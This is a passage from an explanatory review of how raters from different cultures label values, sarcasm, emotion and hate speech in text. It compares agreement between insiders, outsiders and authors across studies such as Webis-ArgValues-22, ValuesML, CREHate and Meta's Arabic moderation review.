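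Kiesel and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to classify American arguments and tested it on arguments from all four regions. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's labels that match the answer key with the share of the key's labels that it finds. It scored 0.25 on American arguments, 0.30 on Indian, 0.21 on Chinese and 0.20 on African. The researchers call results like these first evidence that a cross-cultural list of values could lead to methods that work across sources.

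But classifiers are scored on the Chinese arguments against the American raters' labels. Suppose 20 arguments about ageing parents rest on gratitude, and the raters marked all 20 as conformity. A classifier that had learned this habit from the raters would get full marks on them, and one that recognised the gratitude would get none. The scores therefore show how well the raters' habits carry over from American texts to foreign ones, not whether anyone read the foreign texts correctly.

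### More foreign texts, the same raters

The successor to this dataset has more variety in its texts but not in its raters. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments and raised the share from outside the United States from 5% to 20%. It kept the 100 Chinese arguments unchanged and added 299 Indian arguments, 1,098 from an online consultation about the future of the European Union, 80 from *New York Times* editorials and 279 from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of sermons, letters and sayings attributed to Ali ibn Abi Talib, a central figure of early Islam.

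Thirteen of the original 27 raters came back to label the new arguments, using the same questions. Their alpha was 0.41, down from 0.49. It is unclear whether the foreign texts caused the drop, because about 3,000 of the 4,780 new arguments came from the same American collection as before and there are no separate figures for each source. Other factors, such as the smaller group of raters, could also have caused it.

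The team took the religious arguments from Farsi translations of the Arabic. They copied some premises word for word, condensed others, wrote conclusions for them, and reworded a few to argue the opposite side. A program then translated everything into English, and native Farsi speakers checked the result.

The most common label for these arguments was "have a comfortable life", at 13%, ahead of "have a good reputation" at 11% and "be holding religious faith" at 10%. This might be a fair summary of 279 short extracts without their context, though a Muslim reader might find it an odd summary of a book of sermons.

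At least one label looks like a mistake. One argument says that we should be kind to everyone because other people are either our brothers in religion or our equals in creation. It ended up with no value, although the list includes being loving and being helpful. Culture is an unlikely explanation, because a rater can recognise kindness in that argument without knowing anything about Islam. Arguments without a value were also more common among those from the *New York Times* (12 of 80) than among the religious ones (5 of 279).

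Classifiers had more trouble with the newspaper too. A version of the Llama 2 language model that the team trained on the main dataset scored an F1 of 0.53 on similar arguments, 0.35 on the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.28 on the *New York Times*. A low score on a foreign source therefore isn't good evidence of cultural misreading, because an American newspaper can be harder to classify than a medieval religious text, and the kind of text may matter more than the culture it comes from.

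Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added a check in which one of them, an expert on values, reviewed 727 arguments on which the raters disagreed. This would catch many careless labels, but not a misreading that all the raters shared. The paper repeats the earlier warning about western raters.

Even raters with similar backgrounds often read an argument differently, and merging their labels hides this. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, went back to each rater's labels. One argument for a multi-party system is that it would bring fresh ideas forward. One rater linked this to universalism, perhaps because more parties give more people a chance. Another chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system solves problems better.

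Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict which arguments the raters would disagree about. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. They suggest using these predictions to decide which arguments need more labels. That should work for ambiguous arguments, but it can't help with arguments that the raters all misread in the same way, because the model learned only from disagreements among four western raters.

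### Nine teams reading their own languages

The obvious remedy is to have people rate texts from their own culture. Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *ValuesML* for political texts in nine languages. Their dataset has 74,231 sentences from 2,648 texts (2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos). The European Commission's research centre coordinated the work, and the data was first used in ValueEval'24, a competition for programs that detect values.

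The 66 raters were researchers who had experience studying values, not online workers. They highlighted passages that expressed a value, chose from 19 values (a finer division of Schwartz's ten), and marked whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, who won the competition, report in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (2024) that the teams worked in their mother tongue. The formal requirement was only high proficiency in the language.

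People can share a language without sharing a culture. Most of the English news articles came from Ireland, while the English manifestos came largely from Britain and the United States, so an expert from any one of these countries would be an outsider to some of the texts.

Raters studied a guide, practised on flashcards of increasing difficulty, and then all labelled the same speech, the European Commission president's 2022 State of the Union address. During the project, the team leaders met every week to settle hard cases. They also taught raters to prefer the value that a text states most directly over values that it only implies. This rule probably helped raters agree, but it also makes the task easier than working out why Mei should come home, where the writer names no value.

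Two experts labelled 82% of the texts, and a single expert labelled 12%. If both experts highlighted the same passage and gave it the same labels, the labels stood. Otherwise a senior expert, called a curator, decided by consulting the guidelines and earlier decisions.

The table shows each team's agreement on the ten basic values before the curators intervened. The last column gives the number of value labels that Legkas and colleagues counted in the labelled data that competitors received.

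| Language | Raters | Texts | Alpha | Value labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 328 | 0.696 | 3,658 |
| French | 6 | 219 | 0.685 | 1,111 |
| Italian | 8 | 276 | 0.610 | 3,262 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 250 | 0.557 | 4,992 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 260 | 0.495 | 3,624 |
| Turkish | 9 | 323 | 0.463 | 4,284 |
| Dutch | 4 | 323 | 0.411 | 3,265 |
| English | 10 | 408 | 0.409 | 2,590 |
| German | 10 | 261 | 0.367 | 3,876 |

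Across all languages, alpha was 0.546 for the ten values and 0.486 for the 19. These figures don't show whether experts reading their own language agree more than the American online workers, whose alpha was 0.49, because agreement was calculated differently. Scharfbillig and colleagues included only passages that two raters had both highlighted, with at least half the words in common, so alpha didn't fall when one expert saw a value where the other saw nothing. The American workers' alpha did count such cases, and they had 54 values to consider.

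### Differences between countries or between teams?

ValuesML avoids the main weakness of the American datasets but has the opposite one. Its design is nested, with each team labelling its own country's texts, so differences between the teams can't be separated from differences between the texts. There are far fewer Hebrew texts than English ones, yet they have nearly twice as many labels. Israeli politicians and journalists may appeal to values more often, or the Hebrew team may have been readier to see a value in a sentence, which is a difference in severity.

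Legkas and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least in part. They say that the teams labelled in different styles, so similar sentences in different languages may have different labels. Their winning program has a separate component for each language, which lets it learn each team's habits. This is sensible in a competition where the same teams supply the answers. But if a researcher used the program to compare Israeli and Irish newspapers, the teams' habits would affect the results.

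Article selection adds to the problem because team leaders chose up to 300 articles that seemed likely to express values, and some leaders may have been pickier than others. Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage, local ways of writing and the raters' sensitivity could all affect how many values a team found.

They did try to make the teams consistent. They translated the highlighted passages into English, looked for passages in different languages that shared at least half their words, and had the team leaders discuss any matches whose labels differed. But the matched passages were often about different things. In one group of matches, the Greek team had applied "dominance" to a remark that Erdogan's closeness to Putin was part of his game, and the German team had applied "tolerance" to a wish to bring Putin and Zelensky together, so both labels could easily be right.

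The speech that all the raters labelled during training would have been more useful. If the Hebrew team had found twice as many values in it as the English team, that would have pointed to a difference between the teams rather than the texts. The paper describes how each team discussed its results but doesn't compare the teams. One speech wouldn't have been enough, since teams might differ more on some topics than others, but a few dozen shared articles would have provided much better evidence.

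Other checks are more encouraging. Raters' own values had only weak and unsystematic links to the labels they chose, so there is little sign that they read those values into the arguments, as Chinese students may have read their own attitude to money into the proverbs. A classifier trained on the dataset also found the most appeals to tradition in the manifestos of conservative parties and the most appeals to nature in those of green parties. This suggests that the labels capture something real about political texts, but it doesn't show that the teams applied the same standard, because the comparison averages each type of party across countries.

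### How well insiders agree with each other

If experts reading their own language disagree this often, we shouldn't expect outsiders to be perfect. It is more useful to compare outsiders with insiders on the same task.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026), twelve raters picked the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Two raters judged each text, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time (kappa = 0.58).

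Ordinary texts would probably produce less agreement. The researchers used only texts on which two AI models agreed about the main value, then took the highest-scoring ones, which removed most of the unclear cases.

The raters agreed with the models' label more often than they agreed with each other. A single rater chose it 78.1% of the time. Both raters chose it for 61.1% of the texts, which is about what would happen if they chose independently of each other (0.781 × 0.781, or 61%). They agreed on some other value for only 1.3% of the texts. So most texts seem to have had one common reading, which individual raters departed from in different ways.

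An outsider who always gave insiders' most common reading would still match a randomly chosen insider only about 78% of the time. An outsider exactly as good as an insider would match one about 62% of the time. American raters who agreed with Russians on 60% of texts would therefore be almost as good as Russian raters.

The ceiling also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, had experts label posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Three experts first took one value at a time and decided whether each of 200 posts expressed it. Their kappa averaged 0.30. Three other experts then labelled 1,000 different posts and could assign several values to each. Their overall kappa was 0.60.

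The experts and the posts were different, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be unwise to apply one study's ceiling on agreement to another. Agreement also varies a great deal between values within a study. Conformity had the lowest kappa in both rounds, at 0.09 and 0.27, while benevolence reached 0.75 in the second. If American raters disagree with Chinese readers about whether Mei's argument rests on conformity, part of the reason may be that people in general agree little about conformity.

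Agreement between raters can almost disappear when the list of values is long and the raters have little training. *Agree to Disagree*, by Pretnar Žagar, published by the University of Helsinki, describes an exercise for a research project on automated decision-making. Colleagues labelled 20 passages about AI from parliamentary speeches in each language, giving each passage up to three of 67 values. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one rater. Agreement was poor on every measure except one, a kappa for the Finnish speeches that just reached "fair" (above 0.2).

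She suggests several reasons. The list of values was long, and some were nearly the same, such as compassion and empathy. One rater gave no label to 7 of the 20 speeches, while another labelled most of those seven. Raters also didn't know whose values to record. In one speech, the British politician Kemi Badenoch said that many colleagues saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but that she hated driving and wanted the time for other things. Both sides arguably wanted independence, Badenoch from the chore of driving and her colleagues from the machine.

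All of these problems would also lower agreement between an outsider and an insider, even though none of them has to do with foreign cultures. Researchers who didn't measure agreement among insiders could mistake these problems for cultural misunderstanding.

### A fair test of the American raters

A fair test would have insiders and outsiders label the same texts with the same instructions, then compare how often insiders agree with each other, how often outsiders agree with each other, and how often an outsider agrees with an insider. If all three rates are about 60%, the outsiders are reading the texts much as insiders do. If agreement is 60% within each group but only 40% between them, the groups tend to read the texts differently. Webis-ArgValues-22 could supply only the rate of agreement among outsiders, and even that isn't reported separately for the foreign arguments.

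The direction of the mistakes also matters. Chetvergov and colleagues tested AI models on the Russian texts too, and the 20 models with usable answers mislabelled 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity but only 2.3% of the conformity texts as tradition. In the clearest cases, the researchers found that the models had reduced an inherited custom to obedience. An outsider might do the same with Mei's argument. Insiders who disagreed about it would probably be split between gratitude and obedience, while outsiders who misunderstood it might nearly all choose obedience, a difference that a single figure for agreement could hide.

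Both Russian studies also found that AI models overestimate openness to change, the group of values that includes independence and excitement. In Milkova and Rudnev's study, experts read posts about enduring hard times as expressing a wish for security and stability, while GPT-4 seemed to treat them as being about personal growth. This might reflect an American bias, but neither study ran the same test on English texts, and the models may make the same mistake there.

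Testing the raters of Webis-ArgValues-22 against insiders would cost around $270. At the original pace and average wage of $8.12 an hour, three insiders could label each of the 250 foreign arguments in about 33 hours of work altogether. With 100 arguments from China, the margin of error on a match rate of 62% would be nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the test would reveal only large misunderstandings. Ideally, the Chinese insiders would also read the original Zhihu answers, because the team may have lost some of the meaning when it shortened and translated them.

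It is harder to say who the insiders are for the African arguments. One of the 50 is that South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown hit the most vulnerable people hardest, and a reader in Dakar may know little more about that than a reader in Ohio.

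## Sarcasm and emotion: checking outsiders against insiders and authors

Researchers have come closer to a fair test of outsiders with sarcasm and emotion than with values. Readers have to infer sarcasm and emotion too. Someone who writes "I love being ignored" expects readers to understand the opposite, just as the writer who wants Mei to come home expects readers to supply the reason. But researchers can ask writers afterwards whether a sentence was sarcastic, or what they felt, and use the answers as first-party labels to measure a rater's accuracy as well as agreement between raters.

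A value is a standard that people apply across many situations, whereas sarcasm is a way of saying something and an emotion may pass within an hour. These studies therefore bear on values only by analogy, and the analogy could mislead in either direction. Sarcasm could be easier for outsiders to judge than values, because it often comes with cues, such as an exaggerated "yay", that an argument from duty lacks. It could also be harder, because a sarcastic tweet may depend on last night's football, while a reader needs no news to follow the case for Mei's return.

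### Two Indian linguists and American tweets

*How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016) is a small, early study, now mainly of historical interest. In it, two Indian linguists relabelled 2,278 tweets and 5,854 forum posts that American raters had already marked as sarcastic or not. Both linguists were women over 50 with more than 8,000 hours of experience in labelling English text, so poor English is unlikely to explain their mistakes. On the tweets, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69 but with the American labels at only 0.52 and 0.51.

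Some of the difficulties came from missing facts. One tweet predicted free-flowing football from West Ham with two particular strikers, and the linguists didn't know the players. (West Ham is a London club, so many Americans wouldn't have known them either.)

In other cases the linguists didn't picture the situation. They took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" as sincere because they didn't consider that the writer might have had a long commute or lost the job.

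A third cause was a norm that the linguists didn't share. The sarcasm in "Suns out and I'm working, #yay" depends on the assumption that people would rather be outdoors in the sun. The linguists, who were used to Indian temperatures, weren't sure that a sunny day was pleasant.

A rater can look up an unfamiliar footballer, and the linguists did look up names and slang they didn't know. Unfamiliarity with a norm is harder to fix because a rater may not notice that the writer holds a different one. This is probably also the gap in knowledge that matters most for judging values. For example, a rater who has never thought of looking after parents as gratitude has no reason to look anything up before choosing "conformity".

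Besides misreading some tweets, the linguists also marked more of them as sarcastic than the Americans did. The paper reports how often each linguist matched the Americans on sarcastic tweets and on the rest. Based on these percentages, the linguists marked roughly 820 and 750 tweets as sarcastic, while the Americans marked 506. This difference in severity limits kappa by itself. If the first linguist had marked every tweet that the Americans marked, plus 320 others, her kappa with them would still have been only about 0.67.

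The instructions may have contributed. The American raters had a rule to mark a tweet as not sarcastic if they couldn't tell without the rest of the conversation. Joshi and colleagues don't mention giving the linguists this rule, and report that the linguists became suspicious of every sentence.

On the forum posts, the two linguists agreed with each other at 0.70, but the first matched the American labels at 0.57 and the second at only 0.29. On the roughly 430 posts where they disagreed, the American label matched the first linguist's about 94% of the time. Both were Indian women of about the same age and in the same profession, so being Indian can't fully explain the second linguist's low score.

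### Why a non-significant difference isn't equivalence

Joshi and colleagues also trained some simple classifiers on the American labels and others on the Indian labels, then scored them all against the American labels. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sarcastic text above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With Indian labels, the AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.771 for tweets and from 0.734 to 0.669 for forum posts, but neither fall was statistically significant (p = 0.221 and p = 0.480).

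A p-value of 0.480 means that a difference this large would often appear by chance if the two sets of labels were equally useful. It doesn't show that they are, because the test may have been too weak to detect a real loss. The larger fall also has the higher p-value, which suggests that the measurements were noisy.

To show equivalence, researchers would decide in advance how large a loss they could accept, say 0.02, and then show that the plausible range for the true loss lies below it. The classifiers here lost 0.045 on tweets and 0.065 on forum posts, which is about 14% and 28% of their advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. They used only individual words as clues, so they were poorly equipped to learn sarcasm from anyone's labels. With a better model, the quality of the labels might have made a larger difference.

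The researchers hoped to predict which texts the linguists and the Americans would disagree about, so that developers could send only those texts to insiders. Their predictions were right for 67% of tweets and 76% of forum posts. Always predicting agreement would have been right for about 80% of tweets and 87% of forum posts.

### Agreement between groups and within them

A kappa of 0.52 between Indians and Americans is hard to interpret alone, since it could be low because sarcasm is difficult for everyone. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a way to take this into account. They first calculate a cross-kappa, κₓ, which works like ordinary kappa except that it compares each rater only with raters from the other group. They then divide it by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group:

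normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ_A × κ_B)

A result of 1 means the two groups label the texts the same way apart from random error. The formula adapts Spearman's correction for attenuation, which estimates how strongly two things would correlate if researchers could measure both without error.

Wong and colleagues tried it on four million judgements that raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made about facial expressions in videos. Three of their results show why the division matters.

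| Emotion | Cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed about awe, but raters within each city hardly agreed either, so most of the disagreement is due to awe itself rather than to the difference between cities. Contentment is more worrying because raters within Mexico City agreed fairly well with each other, as did raters within Kuala Lumpur, but there was no agreement between the two cities. The two groups may have seen different things in the faces or used the word differently. A study with raters from only one of these cities would have found respectable agreement and missed this difference.

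Joshi and colleagues didn't calculate this measure, but their figures for tweets allow a rough estimate. Kappa between the linguists and the Americans averaged 0.516. Kappa was 0.686 between the linguists and 0.81 among the Americans, a geometric mean of 0.745. Dividing 0.516 by 0.745 gives 0.69. If the two groups had labelled the tweets alike, the kappa between them would have been about 0.75. The linguists' labels were clearly related to the American ones but couldn't replace them.

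This figure is only approximate. The method requires all the kappas to come from the same texts, but the American 0.81 comes from three raters who labelled a separate sample of 200 tweets, half of which had originally carried a sarcasm hashtag. Kappa depends on how common sarcasm is, so agreement among Americans on the full set might have been different. If it had been 0.65, the result would rise to 0.77. There were also only two linguists, and Wong and colleagues say that confidence intervals for the measure still need work. The measure can't be calculated for the forum posts because nobody reported how well the Americans agreed with each other.

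A low result also doesn't separate misreading from severity. The linguists' readiness to see sarcasm lowers the figure just as a misunderstood joke does.

Irony researchers have since collected data with a more suitable design. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, a 2025 paper, describes 3,000 online exchanges from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, labeled by 74 raters from the same five countries. With this crossed design, researchers can compare how raters from any two countries judge each other's texts. But the median exchange has only five labels, or about one per country, so there is limited data on how well raters from the same country agree.

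### Asking the people who wrote the texts

Both groups in Joshi and colleagues' study were readers, and nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they had meant. Oprea and Magdy (2020) point this out in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*. They instead had 60 Twitter users each submit one sarcastic tweet and three ordinary ones of their own, and asked other people to pick out the sarcastic ones.

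When the authors were British women aged 25 to 34, readers from the same group scored an F1 of 0.64, while American men over 45 scored 0.53. When the authors were American men aged 25 to 34, readers from the same group scored 0.48, while British women over 45 scored 0.40. The second difference was not statistically significant.

Most of the first gap appeared even when readers differed from the authors only in age, not country. British women over 45 scored only 0.55 on the younger British women's tweets. In both comparisons with readers who differed in age, gender and country, the older readers caught nearly as many of the sarcastic tweets as the authors' peers did, but they also marked more ordinary tweets as sarcastic. Joshi and colleagues' linguists, who were over 50, also tended to mark ordinary tweets as sarcastic, so their age may partly explain what looked like an Indian reading of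 American tweets.

Insiders also make many mistakes. In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) asked five native speakers to label each of 1,400 English texts whose authors had said whether they were being sarcastic. Individual raters scored an F1 of 0.52, and the majority vote scored 0.61. The Arabic scores were similar, at 0.53 and 0.67.

On average, 86% of the native English-speaking raters backed the majority's label. But the majority marked 325 texts as sarcastic when the authors had intended only 200 to be, and it was wrong about half the time on those 325.

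Authors can be wrong too. One wrote about losing a follower after mentioning being unwell, added "Dontcha love Twitter", and labelled the text "not sarcastic". Most readers will sympathise with the raters who disagreed. A first-party label is an author's own report, and authors may be careless or have their own idea of what counts as sarcasm. It is still better evidence of what they meant than another reader's guess.

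### Native speakers of Arabic dialects

Arabic allows a closer comparison of insiders and outsiders, because its speakers share a written standard but grow up with dialects that others can find hard to follow. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) used 1,400 texts whose authors had labelled them for dialect and sarcasm. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers then labelled the texts, and each text received five of these labels. The table shows the speakers' F1 scores for sarcasm, with the number of raters in brackets. It leaves out texts in the written standard, which is nobody's home dialect.

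| Raters | Egyptian texts | Levantine texts | Gulf texts | Maghrebi texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that raters tend to understand sarcasm better in their own dialect, and they recommend recruiting native speakers of each dialect. The table only modestly supports this conclusion. In each of the four dialects, at least one group of outsiders matched or beat the native speakers. Levantine raters did better than Egyptians on Egyptian texts and equalled Maghrebi raters on texts from the Maghreb (North Africa west of Egypt). The simple average across the four dialects is 0.54 for native speakers and 0.49 for outsiders.

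Comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them along a row, because a high F1 is easier to reach when sarcasm is common. About 39% of the Maghrebi texts were sarcastic, but only 6% of the Gulf texts were. A rater who scores 0.74 on one dialect and 0.42 on another therefore hasn't necessarily understood the first one better.

On the Gulf texts, Egyptian and Maghrebi raters did much worse than the other two groups. But only ten of those texts were sarcastic, and a single person represents all Gulf speakers, so the study provides little evidence of how Gulf Arabs in general would have done.

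The raters were also poor judges of whether they were outsiders. Egyptian raters mistook more than half of the texts in each of the other varieties for Egyptian. Maghrebi raters who said they didn't know Levantine Arabic scored 0.41 on Levantine texts, while those who said they knew it scored 0.29. Raters generally did better when they had identified the dialect correctly, so testing whether they can do this would probably select better raters than asking which dialects they know.

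### Reading emotions across social groups

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, made a larger comparison, though within one country. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three insiders and three outsiders then labelled each post. The insiders shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the outsiders differed from the author on at least two of these.

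Insiders did slightly better than outsiders. Their average F1 was 0.30, against 0.28, and they found 39% of the emotions that authors had reported, against 35%. Both differences were statistically significant. Insiders' labels matched the author's 32% of the time and outsiders' labels 30% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

When Li and colleagues took a majority vote for each post, calculated F1 for each emotion and averaged the results, insiders scored 0.32 and outsiders 0.28. The median F1 across posts was 0.29 for insiders and zero for outsiders, but this exaggerates the difference. A majority vote often matched none of the author's emotions, and the median becomes zero once that happens for half of the posts.

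Both groups were therefore much further from the authors than from each other. The text often didn't contain enough information. One author introduced a pet dove named Toki and reported love, excitement and optimism, but a reader could hardly have detected the optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, voting together, scored 0.40, which suggests that human readers had missed some clues.

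The insiders' small advantage may not carry over to raters and authors from different countries. The outsiders were Americans reading other Americans, so they shared far more with the authors than a rater in Ohio shares with a writer in Chengdu. The comparison also combines age, gender and race, and the researchers had too few raters to separate their effects.

Observers may also differ from authors in severity. In *CAREBench* (2026), five observers labelled each of 500 personal stories that had already been labelled by their own authors. The observers reported fewer emotions overall and rated negative ones as slightly less intense.

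When observers and authors disagree about an emotion, a model trained on observers' labels can disagree with authors too. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained such models and tested them on speakers' reports of their own feelings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and about zero for how calm or excited the speaker felt. The score for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something personally significant.

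### When outsiders differ on only some texts

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found a difference between raters that depended on the dialect of the text, unlike a difference in severity, which applies to all texts. They studied 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American Vernacular English. Three raters were African Americans who spoke the dialect, and nine were outsiders who didn't.

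Insiders generally marked more emotion than outsiders in both kinds of tweet, but outsiders marked disgust more often in tweets with many dialect features. If outsiders were simply more reluctant to see emotion, they would have marked less disgust too. Their labels were also more closely related to swearing than the insiders' were. This pattern is differential rater functioning, and it could arise if outsiders don't know a norm that insiders share. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which is often playful among African Americans.

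Several emotion classifiers had a similar problem. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly labeled 25% of those with few dialect features as angry and 60% of those with many. The correct labels for the tweets with many dialect features came from the three insiders, most often two per tweet, rather than from the people who wrote the tweets. The results therefore show that outsiders' and classifiers' labels differ from insiders' labels, but not how often the insiders' labels matched what the writers felt.

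### Arabic posts on Facebook and Instagram

The people who review posts for Meta are raters too, and their mistakes can remove people's posts from public view. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine how it handled posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (September 2022), BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content in proportion to the number of users.

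One possible cause was that Meta's system may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, which BSR asked Meta to investigate. Others included a shortage of reviewers when cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. BSR also had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules.

At least one error did involve a missing fact. A worker at an outside contractor was copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta's search then stopped showing the hashtag, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

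BSR also thought Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. One reason was that they learned from reviewers' decisions and so probably reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who didn't know the language or culture well enough. If so, sending new posts to better reviewers would not by itself correct the mistakes the classifiers had already learned.

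In November 2024 Meta launched a system that detects an Arabic post's dialect and sends the post to the reviewers most likely to understand it. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) says it expects more accurate decisions, but gives no error rates from before or after the change.

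## The same posts judged for offence in many countries

American and Indian raters agree almost completely about simple cases of right and wrong. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. It includes short first-person scenarios, such as "I broke into a building", labelled by whether the act is clearly wrong. Ten English-speaking raters in India relabelled each short scenario in the test set, and their majority vote matched the American label 93.9% of the time.

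Hendrycks and colleagues had made the scenarios easy on purpose. They asked writers for one act that was clearly wrong and one that wasn't, and avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment. Five raters then relabelled each scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. Many of the scenarios this removed would probably have divided Indians too.

Taking a vote also raises the figure. If each Indian rater had matched the American label 70% of the time, and their mistakes had been independent, a vote of ten would have matched it about 90% of the time. A developer who buys one label per text wouldn't get this benefit.

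The Indian raters didn't relabel the dataset's longer scenarios, which run to six paragraphs, or a set of about 1,000 contentious ones that had split Reddit voters. Mei's choice between Toronto and her parents would belong with the contentious ones. The test also didn't have Americans judge scenarios written in India.

In the main text, Hendrycks and colleagues take the remaining 6% as a sign that cultures disagree about some of the answers, but in an appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a mismatch came from disagreement or misunderstanding.

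Raters agree much less about whether a post is hateful or offensive, a judgement that also goes into safety ratings of chatbot answers. The post's author can't settle the question either, because someone who posts a slur may sincerely say they meant no harm. Studies of offence therefore have no labels from the people who wrote the posts, so they can show whether groups agree but seldom which group is right.

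### Five countries and 1,580 posts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had raters from the United States, Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa label the same 1,580 English posts as hate or not. Five raters from each country labelled every post, and the majority decided that country's label. The dataset, CREHate, includes 980 posts from an existing and mostly American dataset. The researchers collected 150 more from each of the other four countries by searching Reddit and YouTube for groups and insults that local people had listed.

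All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts, but one dissenting country is enough to break unanimity, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Australia and Britain agreed most often, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, at 74.0%.

Some disagreement is inevitable when five people represent a country. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two groups of five at random and compared their majority votes. These random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% for groups from two different countries. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of country, because the random groups also contained people from different countries. But most of the disagreement would have occurred without grouping people by nationality.

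Raters from the same country didn't agree very well either, with alpha ranging from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports somewhat higher figures for sorting English posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, with kappas of 0.63 for India, 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya.

Singapore's labels differed most from the others. Lee and colleagues found that countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less (a correlation of −0.66). However, the four largest distances all involve Singapore, so the correlation mostly reflects how unusual Singapore's labels were. Singapore's raters also came from a different recruitment platform, which might account for part of the difference.

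### Posts from home and posts from abroad

The table shows how often the CREHate raters answered "I don't know", as a percentage of their answers. Nobody can score these raters for accuracy, but the percentages give some idea of where they had trouble.

| Origin of posts | Australian raters | British raters | Singaporean raters | South African raters | American raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
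| Britain | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Singapore | 8.8 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| South Africa | 14.0 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Mostly United States | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Australian, British, Singaporean and South African raters all chose "I don't know" least often for posts from their own country. Australians chose it nearly three times as often for South African posts as for Australian ones. The South African posts mention things like the Boers and a party called the EFF.

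The Americans hardly ever answered "I don't know". They were highly experienced online workers, and Lee and colleagues suggest that such workers may avoid that answer. In the instructions, the team also encouraged everyone to pick hate or non-hate where possible, and warned that it might reject the work of people who repeatedly answered "I don't know". Raters were therefore probably confused more often than their answers show.

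Countries also agreed less about the posts collected from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa (76.2% for an average pair) than about the mostly American ones (80.5%). The gap may reflect the different way Lee and colleagues chose the new posts, rather than unfamiliar references. Two local raters screened each post first, and the team took equal numbers of posts with zero, one and two votes for hate, so local raters had already disagreed about a third of them.

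Another complication is that the instructions told raters to think about how people of their nationality would see each post. Their ratings are therefore partly predictions about their compatriots, and the American students in Hsee and Weber's experiment were poor at predicting other Americans' choices.

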